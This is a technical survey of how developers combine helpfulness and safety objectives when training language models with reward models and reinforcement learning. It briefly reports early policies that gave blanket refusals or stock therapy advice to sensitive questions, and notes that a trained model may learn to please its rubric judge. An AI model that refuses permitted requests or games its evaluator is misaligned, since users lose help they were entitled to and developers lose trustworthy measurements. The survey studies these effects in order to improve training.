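The coin toss has balanced averages, but half the users get full details with no warnings and the other half get a refusal. A developer who cares about what each user receives should take the minimum score across objectives for each answer, then average those minimums.

| Policy | Average helpfulness and safety | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
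|---|---|---|---|
| Full details, no warnings | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, cautious answer | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Coin toss between the first two | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Taking the minimum before averaging rather than after reverses the ranking of the last two policies, and it also determines whether a single reward is enough. The minimum of an answer's helpfulness and safety is a number for that answer, so a reward model can output it and reinforcement learning can maximise its average. The minimum of the two averages isn't a property of any single answer, so a reward model that scores one answer at a time can't output it.

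The two versions of the rule violate different assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem. Taking the minimum for each answer satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms but violates Pareto indifference. The coin toss has the same averages as an answer that scores 0.5 on both objectives, yet the developer prefers that answer. Taking the minimum of the averages satisfies Pareto indifference but violates independence. The first two policies are equally good, but mixing the second half and half with the first gives a score of 0.5, while mixing the first with itself gives 0.

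Subramani and colleagues prove that non-linear rules for combining the returns of each trajectory can express the same rankings of policies as functions that give every trajectory one number. They choose step rewards so that no two trajectories have the same return. Each return then identifies one trajectory, so a rule can assign that trajectory any value. They acknowledge that the proof relies on allowing very irregular rules.

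Rules that rank policies by their average score on each objective can express rankings that no single reward can. For example, a developer may want a certain answer to appear at least half the time, without caring how much more often it appears. A reward that favours the answer would rank giving it every time above giving it half the time. With enough objectives, rules for averages can express any numerical ranking of the lotteries that policies produce. However, the construction needs one objective for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 500 for a task with 10 states and 5 actions.

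Which version a developer should use depends on who experiences the results. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a patient, who goes through a treatment once and cares about that outcome, with a company that processes many videos a day and cares about average speed and power use. Someone who asks a language model about a dose is in the patient's position. A limit on the share of all the model's answers that may be harmful applies to an average, like the company's goals.

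In tasks with several steps, a developer can also apply a rule to each step. All three versions agree if the rule is a weighted sum, but an example from Mertens and colleagues shows how they can otherwise differ. An employer assigns three workers to three toxic tasks for 30 days, and harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month. When they applied the rule to daily doses, training kept each worker on the task that suited their skill. If the most skilled worker always does the most toxic task, the expected daily doses are about 17.5, 10 and 8. All three are below 25, but the most skilled worker receives about 525 over the month, which is above 400.

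Training with the rule applied to each month's totals produced a rotation that kept everyone near 400. Training with it applied to averages over many months protected the two more skilled workers and overexposed the third. This second difference probably comes from the use of different training algorithms. By the formula for monthly harm, a schedule that gives everyone 400 scores 1.5 out of 3, while always giving the least skilled worker the most toxic task scores nearly 2. The training for monthly totals therefore seems to have missed a schedule that its own rule ranks higher.

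### Aversion to risk

Non-linear rules can matter even with one objective. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns a total reward of 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble averages 5.5, but a cautious developer may prefer the certain 5. Economists usually model such caution by averaging a concave function of the total, meaning a function that rises more slowly as the total grows. With the square root, the certain option scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66.

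Skalse and Abate prove that adjusting the step rewards can't produce the same effect if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the new reward has to rank every conceivable trajectory as the old one did. Under these conditions, the new return must equal the old return times a positive constant, plus another constant. Square roots don't have this form, and neither do the exponential, logarithmic and quadratic functions that economists use for risk aversion.

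The right amount of caution depends on what the agent has already earned. An agent with nothing should refuse the gamble above, but an agent with 100 should accept it, because the average of √111 and √100 is about 10.27, while √105 is about 10.25. A step reward that doesn't depend on the running total can't account for this difference.

The theorem has an exception that covers language models. In a tree-shaped environment, where no two paths lead to the same state, a step reward can produce any transformation of the return. Text generation has this structure because the state is all the text so far, so a score for a finished answer or conversation can use a square root, a minimum or any other function.

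Skalse and Abate treat the exception as minor because designing such a reward usually requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward may not work in a different one. These objections are weaker for finished text, because a score that depends only on the transcript doesn't require a model of user behaviour and stays the same if that behaviour changes.

Their results on what they call modal tasks do depend on the environment. Suppose a developer wants an agent to always be able to undo its changes. The developer has to judge the agent by what it could still do, as well as by what it did. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this by penalising every state from which the agent can't return. But no ordinary reward expresses it in all environments, because the same action may be reversible in one and permanent in another.

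### Objectives with different discount rates

Even a weighted sum can fail if the objectives discount the future at different rates. Pitis gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, so the agent cares little about future play. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

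| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent will face the same choice in the same state, and will again prefer to play for one more day. So it puts off work every day, which is the worst plan in the table, with a value of 1.00.

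Choosing different weights doesn't solve the general problem. Pitis proves that when discount rates can differ, no method of combining objectives meets all of the following conditions. Each objective, and the combination, must satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The combination must also satisfy Pareto indifference and dynamic consistency, which means that today's preferences between plans for tomorrow match tomorrow's. The method must work for any set of objectives and give each one some influence.

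The proof compares two plans that start tomorrow. Suppose that, valued tomorrow, they differ by p in play and by q in work, for a total difference of p + q. Valued today, with play discounted by 0.5 and work by 0.9, the difference is 0.5p + 0.9q. The axioms require today's difference to be the same multiple of tomorrow's for every pair of plans, but the multiple is 0.9 when the plans tie on play and 0.5 when they tie on work. The two multiples match only if the discount factors are equal, and weighting the objectives doesn't change this because the weights cancel in each case.

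Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on history. After each day, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. On the second day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

The reward is no longer Markovian in the original state, but adding one number per objective to the state makes it Markovian again, so the agent doesn't have to remember everything it did. In this example, adding the number of days that have passed is enough, because the weights depend only on that.

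To stay consistent, the agent must follow its first day's preferences forever. Pitis thinks this is wrong for a system that serves successive generations, and proposes gradually replacing the old weights with current ones. In one variant of the example, over the first ten days the agent comes to value an occasional day of play. Judged by its first day's preferences, its plan is worth 3.200 if it keeps the original weights, 3.105 if it carries over 90% of the old weights at each step, and 2.635 if it carries nothing over. With 90% carried over, it eventually plays every ten days.

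This does not affect a chatbot that receives one score for a finished answer, because there are no later rewards to discount. It could affect an agent that works for months on behalf of people who differ in patience.

### Training with non-linear rules

Recent work has made non-linear rules easier to use in tasks with many steps. When the rule applies to each trajectory, the agent needs to know its running total on every objective. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an example in which the rule multiplies the totals on two objectives. An agent that has earned nothing should choose a future worth (1, 1) over one worth (10, 0), since the products are 1 and 0. If it already has (0, 10), the totals become (1, 11) and (10, 10), and it should choose the second future, since the products are now 11 and 100.

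Their main example is a taxi with time for three rides in one neighbourhood, two in another, or one in each, giving totals of (3, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1). As with the painkiller policies, no weights make the balanced option best. Tossing a coin between the extremes gives averages of 1.5 and 1, whose product is 1.5, compared with 1 for the balanced option, but each day one neighbourhood gets no rides. To serve both, the taxi must complete a ride in the first neighbourhood and then leave it, so what it should do depends on whether it has completed that ride as well as on its location.

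Peng and colleagues add the running totals and the remaining time to the state and round the totals to a grid to limit the number of states. For a fixed number of objectives and a rule without sudden jumps, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy without considering every possible history. The number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) trains policies from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Each step's reward is the change that step causes in the rule's value, as in the history-based rewards that Bowling and colleagues describe, but the state needs only the running totals and the time, not the full history. Existing algorithms then need only minor changes.

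Rules for averages need a different kind of training, because the benefit of an action depends on what the policy does everywhere else. Suppose a policy averages 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and the developer wants to maximise the product of the two. A small gain in safety then raises the product four times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. Skalse and Abate suggest following the gradient of the rule during training. At each step, this means maximising a weighted sum, here with weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on safety, but the weights change as the averages do. Some methods for training language models under a safety constraint also adjust weights in this way.

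Kim and colleagues combine both kinds of rule in an objective that applies one function to each trajectory, averages the results and applies another function to the averages. For example, a developer could use a non-linear score to measure each user's satisfaction, then balance average satisfaction between two groups of users. The first function can become part of the reward, but the second can't unless it is linear.

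### The dispute over whether reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) set off a dispute about how much a single reward can do when they proposed, in *Reward is enough*, that intelligence and its abilities can all be understood as ways of maximising reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover them and social skill to mislead thieves. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and build a company. On this view, a simple reward in a rich enough environment could produce general intelligence.

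They also argue that a scalar reward can represent many kinds of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and risk aversion. They treat multi-objective learning as a special case of reward maximisation and expect solutions to the general problem to cover it.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a vector of rewards is the more general case, since a scalar is a vector with one entry. They point out that a weighted sum can miss good compromises and that no scalar can represent absolute priorities. They also think maximising one simple reward is dangerous, and compare the pebble collector to the hypothetical AI that uses all the world's resources to make paperclips. According to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, Sutton said in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

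The main hypothesis of Silver and colleagues requires only that maximising some reward would produce intelligence, not that every goal has a matching reward, so the theorems about rewards don't test it. Silver and colleagues explicitly separate it from Sutton's reward hypothesis. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward could be enough for some abilities, such as learning and imitation, but doubt that it could account for the full complexity of social intelligence and human language.

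Missed compromises are a valid objection to weighted sums, but not to scalar rewards in general. The short, cautious answer that scored 0.45 on both objectives is such a compromise. If the developer cares about averages and accepts random policies, the coin toss is better on both objectives, so the developer loses nothing by missing the compromise. A developer who cares about each answer can use a non-linear score, which selects the compromise. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that non-linear scores are possible, but object that the agent would receive no reward until the end of an episode, and that something outside the agent would have to keep the running totals. These are practical drawbacks, and developers who score finished answers already accept the first.

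Vamplew and colleagues are right that a single scalar reward can't express rules about averages, such as a minimum average safety rating. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that a reward for each step can't express these rules, and Subramani and colleagues' result on thresholds shows that a score for the whole trajectory can't either.

Skalse and Abate's theorem on risk does not refute the claim about risk aversion, because it applies only to rewards that depend on the current state and action. In the framework of Silver and colleagues, the reward is an observation from the environment and can depend on the agent's entire history.

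A scalar reward can make the relative value of food and water change with an animal's hunger and thirst if both are part of the state. Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology against a single reward, citing these changes and the fact that animals have separate drives. Separate drives show how evolution built animals, but they don't show that one number couldn't represent the resulting preferences.

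Their strongest practical argument is that separate scores make it easier to change goals. An agent that has received only a combined reward has no record of how much each objective contributed. If its developers decide that safety should count for more, it has to collect new rewards and learn again, and it may behave badly in the meantime. With separate scores, the developers can recombine the data they already have. They can also check whether a bad decision came from a wrong score or a wrong trade-off. These advantages hold even if one reward could express the final rule.

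## How training pipelines split preferences and recombine them

Each training step moves a language model's parameters in one direction, so developers who evaluate several objectives separately have to combine the evaluations before or during the update. Some combine them in the training data, others when they compute the reward, and others in the update itself. A few train several models with different trade-offs and let the user choose.

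### Mixing two kinds of comparisons

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, combined the objectives of helpfulness and harmlessness in the data. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two responses at every turn. In some conversations they asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest response, while in others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The main dataset contained about 96,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 44,000 of harmfulness.

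Bai and colleagues fitted one reward model to the mixture, counting the less harmful response as the better one. The balance between the objectives depended on the number of comparisons of each kind. The researchers also tried adjusting it with a weight λ in the loss:

L = L(helpfulness) + λ · L(harmlessness)

Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other kind.

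The weight probably mattered less for large models because the two kinds of comparison came from different kinds of conversation. Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned to tell them apart and score responses accordingly. If the painkiller question came up in a request for help, the labels would favour answer A, which gives the dose, the limit and the exceptions. In an attempt to provoke harm, they might favour D, which gives no figures. The model learned which objective applied to which prompt, but no crowdworker had been asked how much helpfulness to give up to reduce harm.

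The prompts used in reinforcement learning also affected the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Early policies often gave the same exaggerated reply to any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A refusal was enough to score well on harmful prompts, and refusing is easier to learn than helping. The labelling method made this worse because crowdworkers continued each provocative conversation from the more harmful response, so after the first turn the data contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They recommended that other developers ask people to choose the better response in both helpfulness and provocative conversations.

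A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), kept the objectives separate for longer. It started with models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, then used AI feedback to train them to be harmless.

### Weights inside the reward model

A reward model can also score several attributes of an answer and combine them in its last step. People rate each answer on every attribute, the model learns to predict the ratings, and the reward is a weighted sum of its predictions:

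r(x, y) = w₁·s₁(x, y) + … + w_k·s_k(x, y)

NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, released in 2023, contains ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A developer can give verbosity a negative weight so that answers don't score well merely for being long.

With fixed weights, the tradeoff between attributes is the same for every prompt. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, instead has a small network that computes the weights from the prompt, so each w_k becomes a function g_k(x). Suppose the attributes are helpfulness and safety, and answer A is rated 3 on both, while D is rated 1 for helpfulness and 4 for safety. With equal weights, A scores 3 and D scores 2.5. If the user mentions liver disease, the network might reduce the weight on helpfulness to 0.2 and raise the weight on safety to 0.8. A still scores 3, but D now scores 3.4. D ranks above A whenever the weight on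 helpfulness is below a third.

ArmoRM's weighting network learned to set these weights from comparisons of whole answers rather than from attribute ratings, so they reflect the same kind of overall judgement that an ordinary reward model is trained on. The separate scores do let a developer see which attributes made an answer's reward high or low.

### Switching between two reward models

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes two complete reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. They followed different guidelines for each objective. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in total.

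For the safety comparisons, annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. Both responses were safe in 47% of the pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred response was safe in the remaining 18%. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer safer responses. The safety data therefore had no pairs in which some other quality outweighed the difference between safe and unsafe.

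During reinforcement learning, Meta used only one of the two scores for each response. With both scores between 0 and 1, the rule was:

R(x, y) = R_safety(x, y) if the prompt was tagged as risky or R_safety(x, y) < 0.15

R(x, y) = R_helpfulness(x, y) otherwise

Meta then converted the results back to unbounded scores with the inverse of the logistic function and rescaled them to a standard average and spread. This made training more stable and kept the reward balanced against the penalty for drifting from the original model.

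The table applies the rule to three painkiller answers with invented scores. F is the answer that recommends ten times the safe dose.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward, ordinary prompt | Reward, tagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The tag determines whether A or D scores higher, and F scores badly in either case. A single reward can express this rule, even though the rule isn't a weighted sum, because it applies to each answer separately.

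On Meta's safety test set, 89% of responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of unsafe responses scored that low. The threshold would therefore miss many unsafe responses to untagged prompts.

The rule also puts the outputs of two different models on the same scale. On an ordinary prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 receives a reward of 0.14, so it would beat a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.10.

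### Rubrics scored item by item or as a whole

Developers can also divide quality into criteria specific to each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues did this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) for questions in medicine and science, using language models instead of human judges. One model read a reference answer to each question and wrote a rubric of seven to 20 criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Another model, GPT-4o mini, used the rubric to judge the answers of the model being trained.

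Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r(x, y) = (w₁·c₁ + … + w_k·c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

"Rubrics as Rewards" sets the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10.

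A rubric for the painkiller question might look like this:

| Criterion | Label | Weight | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the usual dose | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the daily limit | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains who should take less | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Covers missed doses | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids recommending an unsafe dose | Pitfall | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

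The weights add up to 3.9, so A scores 0.92 (3.6/3.9), B scores 0.49 and D scores 0.23. An answer that met every criterion except the last would score 0.77, well above B, even though it recommended an unsafe dose.

The implicit version did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret and control but sometimes brittle. An implicit judge can let one dangerous error decide the score, but the developer has no formula that shows how the judge trades one criterion off against another.

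The experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the implicit version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's overall rating without a rubric. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was up to 7%. GPT-4o mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so part of the HealthBench gain could come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. This is less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond because its questions are multiple choice.

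Another experiment compared several sources of feedback, using HealthBench prompts for both training and testing:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

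The rubrics that models wrote from reference answers were about as useful as those people wrote. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt worked less well in the main experiments because they missed what mattered for a particular question.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* lists other ways to combine criteria: learning how to combine the scores, multiplying the scores of individual steps, or comparing two answers criterion by criterion.

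### A reward, a cost and a learned multiplier

In all these designs, developers settle the trade-off before the policy learns from the reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) kept adjusting it during training. Crowdworkers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it passed every check. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

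The helpfulness rankings gave an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels gave a cost model, C, in which higher numbers mean more harm. For each pair, the cost model's loss was

−log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − log σ(s(worse)·C(worse)) − log σ(s(better)·C(better))

where s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term fits the rankings. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. In effect, each label compares an answer with an imaginary one exactly on the border of safety. Comparisons alone would leave the scores for each prompt free to shift up or down together, but the labels tie them to a meaningful zero.

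Dai and colleagues wanted the most helpful policy whose every answer had a cost of zero or less. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

A larger d makes the limit stricter. To solve this problem, they trained the policy on R − λ·C and adjusted the multiplier λ as they went. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, gives the update

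ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · J

where J is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and α sets the speed of adjustment. While the policy is too harmful, λ rises and safety counts for more. Once the policy is safe enough, J becomes negative and λ falls. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) divides the combined loss by 1 + λ. With λ at 1, reward and cost then have equal weight, and with λ at 4 their weights are 20% and 80%.

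Suppose the only possible answers are B, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and D, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The reference model gives each half the time, and β, the weight on the penalty for departing from it, is 1. Without a limit on cost, the best policy gives B 73% of the time. If d is 0.2, the average cost can be at most −0.2, so the policy can give B at most 40% of the time. A multiplier of 0.70 on the cost lowers B's share to 40%. The policy can still give the harmful answer, B, that often because D's negative cost brings down the average.

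A developer who had used a fixed weight of 0.70 from the start would have reached the same policy. More generally, suppose training can reach any policy and some policy meets the limit with room to spare. With the penalty for drifting, the best policy under the limit is then also the best policy for some fixed weight. A learned multiplier has the advantage of finding that weight without a search.

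In practice, Dai and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's learned multiplier did better than seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the learned multiplier. Either the best fixed weight lay between those they tried, or changing the weight during training helped the model learn.

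The researchers applied the whole method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. On their test prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%, and people also rated the final model as more helpful. The multiplier was not the only source of this improvement, because each round used newly collected comparisons, and from the second round the researchers attacked the model to find prompts on which it still failed.

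### Testing the limit before release

Safe RLHF aims for a limit on average cost but doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a test. They set aside some prompts before training. During training they used a stricter limit:

(average cost) + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

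The extra term leaves a margin for error that depends on the amount of test data and on δ, the highest acceptable chance of releasing a model that breaks the limit. After training, the algorithm calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost over the reserved prompts. If the bound is above τ, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

Suppose τ is 0, δ is 10%, and the costs on the test prompts average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 2. With 400 prompts, the upper bound is 0.03, so the model fails. With 1,600 prompts and the same mean and standard deviation, the bound is −0.04, so the model passes.

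In 30 trials with δ at 10%, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate had been 10%, this result would have had only a 4% chance of occurring. Chittepu and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model under each of five limits. Their method met all five and Safe RLHF broke the two strictest, although they ran each method only once per limit. On 100 other prompts, GPT-4 judged their model more helpful than the Safe RLHF model 55% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time.

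The guarantee applies to the average score from the learned cost model, not the proportion of harmful answers. It depends on users' prompts resembling the test prompts, so it doesn't cover people who reword prompts to get around the model's safeguards. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. A score of zero from such a model doesn't necessarily separate safe answers from harmful ones, so a guarantee that the average is below zero is hard to interpret.

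### Normalising each reward before adding

Even when a developer simply adds up the rewards, the order of the calculations can matter. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt, usually divides each reward's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

A larger advantage makes the policy change more. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this division can hide how many objectives an answer met.

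A group might have two answers, each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1. If the answers' total rewards are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, but the advantages are the same, so the policy gets no stronger signal for meeting both objectives than for meeting one.

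Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. When two answers have total rewards of 0 and 2, the better answer gets 0.71 for each of the two rewards, or 1.41 in all.

| Total rewards of the two answers | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages in GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
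| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

GDPO then rescales the advantages across all prompts in the batch. This keeps their overall size stable when a developer adds rewards and preserves the differences between groups.

In Liu and colleagues' example with three answers, GRPO and GDPO both give every answer an advantage of zero, although they mistakenly write that GDPO's advantages would be non-zero. The first two answers earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are zero. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds them, but the second reward is 1 exactly when the first is 0, so the normalised rewards cancel.

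GDPO also changes how much each objective counts relative to the others. Suppose only the first of four answers is correct, and only the second and third have the right format. The first three answers each have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives them equal advantages. GDPO gives 0.63 to the correct answer and 0.37 to each of the two with the right format, because a success counts for more when it is rarer within the group. The balance between objectives therefore depends on how often the model already meets each one, as well as on the developer's weights.

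The experiments used rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct or short enough, with no human preference labels. The table gives some of the results.

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
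| | Answers over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Before this training, the smaller DeepSeek model scored 29.8% on AIME but exceeded the length limit 91.5% of the time. GDPO therefore shortened its answers with almost no loss of accuracy, while GRPO made it less accurate. On some easier mathematics tests, however, GRPO was slightly more accurate. In a programming experiment with three rewards, models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO led to fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs.

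Skipping the division by the standard deviation also separates the first two cases, giving advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses this variant, and the GLM-5 report describes the same calculation for training on agent tasks. But in the tool-using experiment, a model trained this way never learned the required format.

Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model's answers were too long, because short answers were much easier to learn than correct ones. Liu and colleagues had more success when they rewarded an answer for being short only if it was also correct. With GDPO, this condition raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Like Meta's switch between reward models, it is a non-linear rule that applies to each answer separately.

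### Leaving the trade-off to the user

A developer who doesn't want to choose one trade-off for everyone can train several policies. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, describe the usual approach, which trains a separate policy for each list of weights w:

maximise E[w₁·r₁(x, y) + … + w_k·r_k(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Each policy still learns from one number, and a weighted sum can miss some good compromises. The number of policies also grows quickly with the number of objectives. With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives require 11 policies, three require 66 and five require 1,001.

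Li and colleagues combine gradients instead of rewards. An objective's gradient points in the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises that objective fastest. An older method finds a mixture of the gradients that raises every objective by the same amount, and stops when no small change would improve them all. That method can hold back an objective that still has a lot of room for improvement, so Li and colleagues rescale the gradients before mixing them. If helpfulness's gradient is four times as long as safety's, the simplest version of their method raises helpfulness four times as much.

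On one dataset, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with this method scored 7.5 for helpfulness and 7.9 for harmlessness, compared with 5.0 and 1.8 for a model trained with Safe RLHF. The share of harmless answers was 84%, compared with 68% for Safe RLHF. Training on helpfulness alone gave scores of 9.5 for helpfulness and −11.8 for harmlessness.

A second version of the method scales every gradient to the same length, multiplies each by the user's weight for that objective, and adds the results. These weights set how strongly each objective affects an update, not how much of one score the user would give up for another. With two objectives and unequal weights, the weighted gradients can never cancel, even when they point in opposite directions. If training continued indefinitely, the model would keep changing until the objective with the larger weight couldn't improve any further.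 Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would then lead to the same policy as 0.9 and 0.1, so the compromise a user gets depends partly on when the developer stops training.

Developers can set minimum scores for some objectives instead of weighting them. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) maximises one objective while keeping the others above thresholds that the developer can adjust. This suits a developer who can say how safe a model must be but not how much helpfulness to give up for a given gain in safety.

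The scores can be combined as late as text generation. The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during generation, so a developer can change the trade-off without retraining.

Separate policies may also help a user who can't rank A against D, because the user can look at what each policy produces instead of stating an exchange rate in advance. But the user still has to pick one policy, and that choice doesn't show that the others were worse.

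### What recent model reports disclose

In recent reports, AI developers describe splitting the reward by scoring method as well as by objective. GLM-5's developers, for example, combined fixed rules, generative judges and trained reward models. These methods can offset one another's weaknesses even if they all measure the same quality.

NVIDIA's 2025 report on Nemotron 3 Nano gives a more exact recipe, in which the reward has a separate term that favours shorter answers. The judge model combines all other considerations, including ones that can conflict, such as completeness and caution, into a single helpfulness score, much as the judge that reads a whole rubric does.

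Developers also separate some objectives by training stage. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle, hard-to-quantify preferences, while a later stage improves performance on tasks that a program can check. The balance between these objectives depends partly on how long each stage lasts and how much the later one changes what the model learned earlier, and no single formula sets it.

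## What splitting preferences gains and costs in experiments

Splitting a judgement into several scores could help because the separate scores are easier to learn than an overall score, or because one number can't represent what people prefer. Most experiments bear only on the first reason. If the sum of the separate scores predicts people's choices better than an ordinary reward model does, one number was still enough, because the sum is itself one number per answer. To show that one number isn't enough, researchers would have to find choices that no single score can fit. For example, a judge might repeatedly decline to rank D, the safer answer about the painkiller, against either A or E, while always preferring E to A.

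### The same answers, rated and compared

Reward models trained on ratings were hard to compare with those trained on comparisons, because the two kinds of label usually came from different datasets. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both for the same answers. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt on HelpSteer's five attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity, using a five-point scale. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better.

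Helpfulness ratings and pairwise preferences mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in ratings and the strength of the preference. Comparisons also picked up finer differences, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings.

Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on these labels and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better.

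| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
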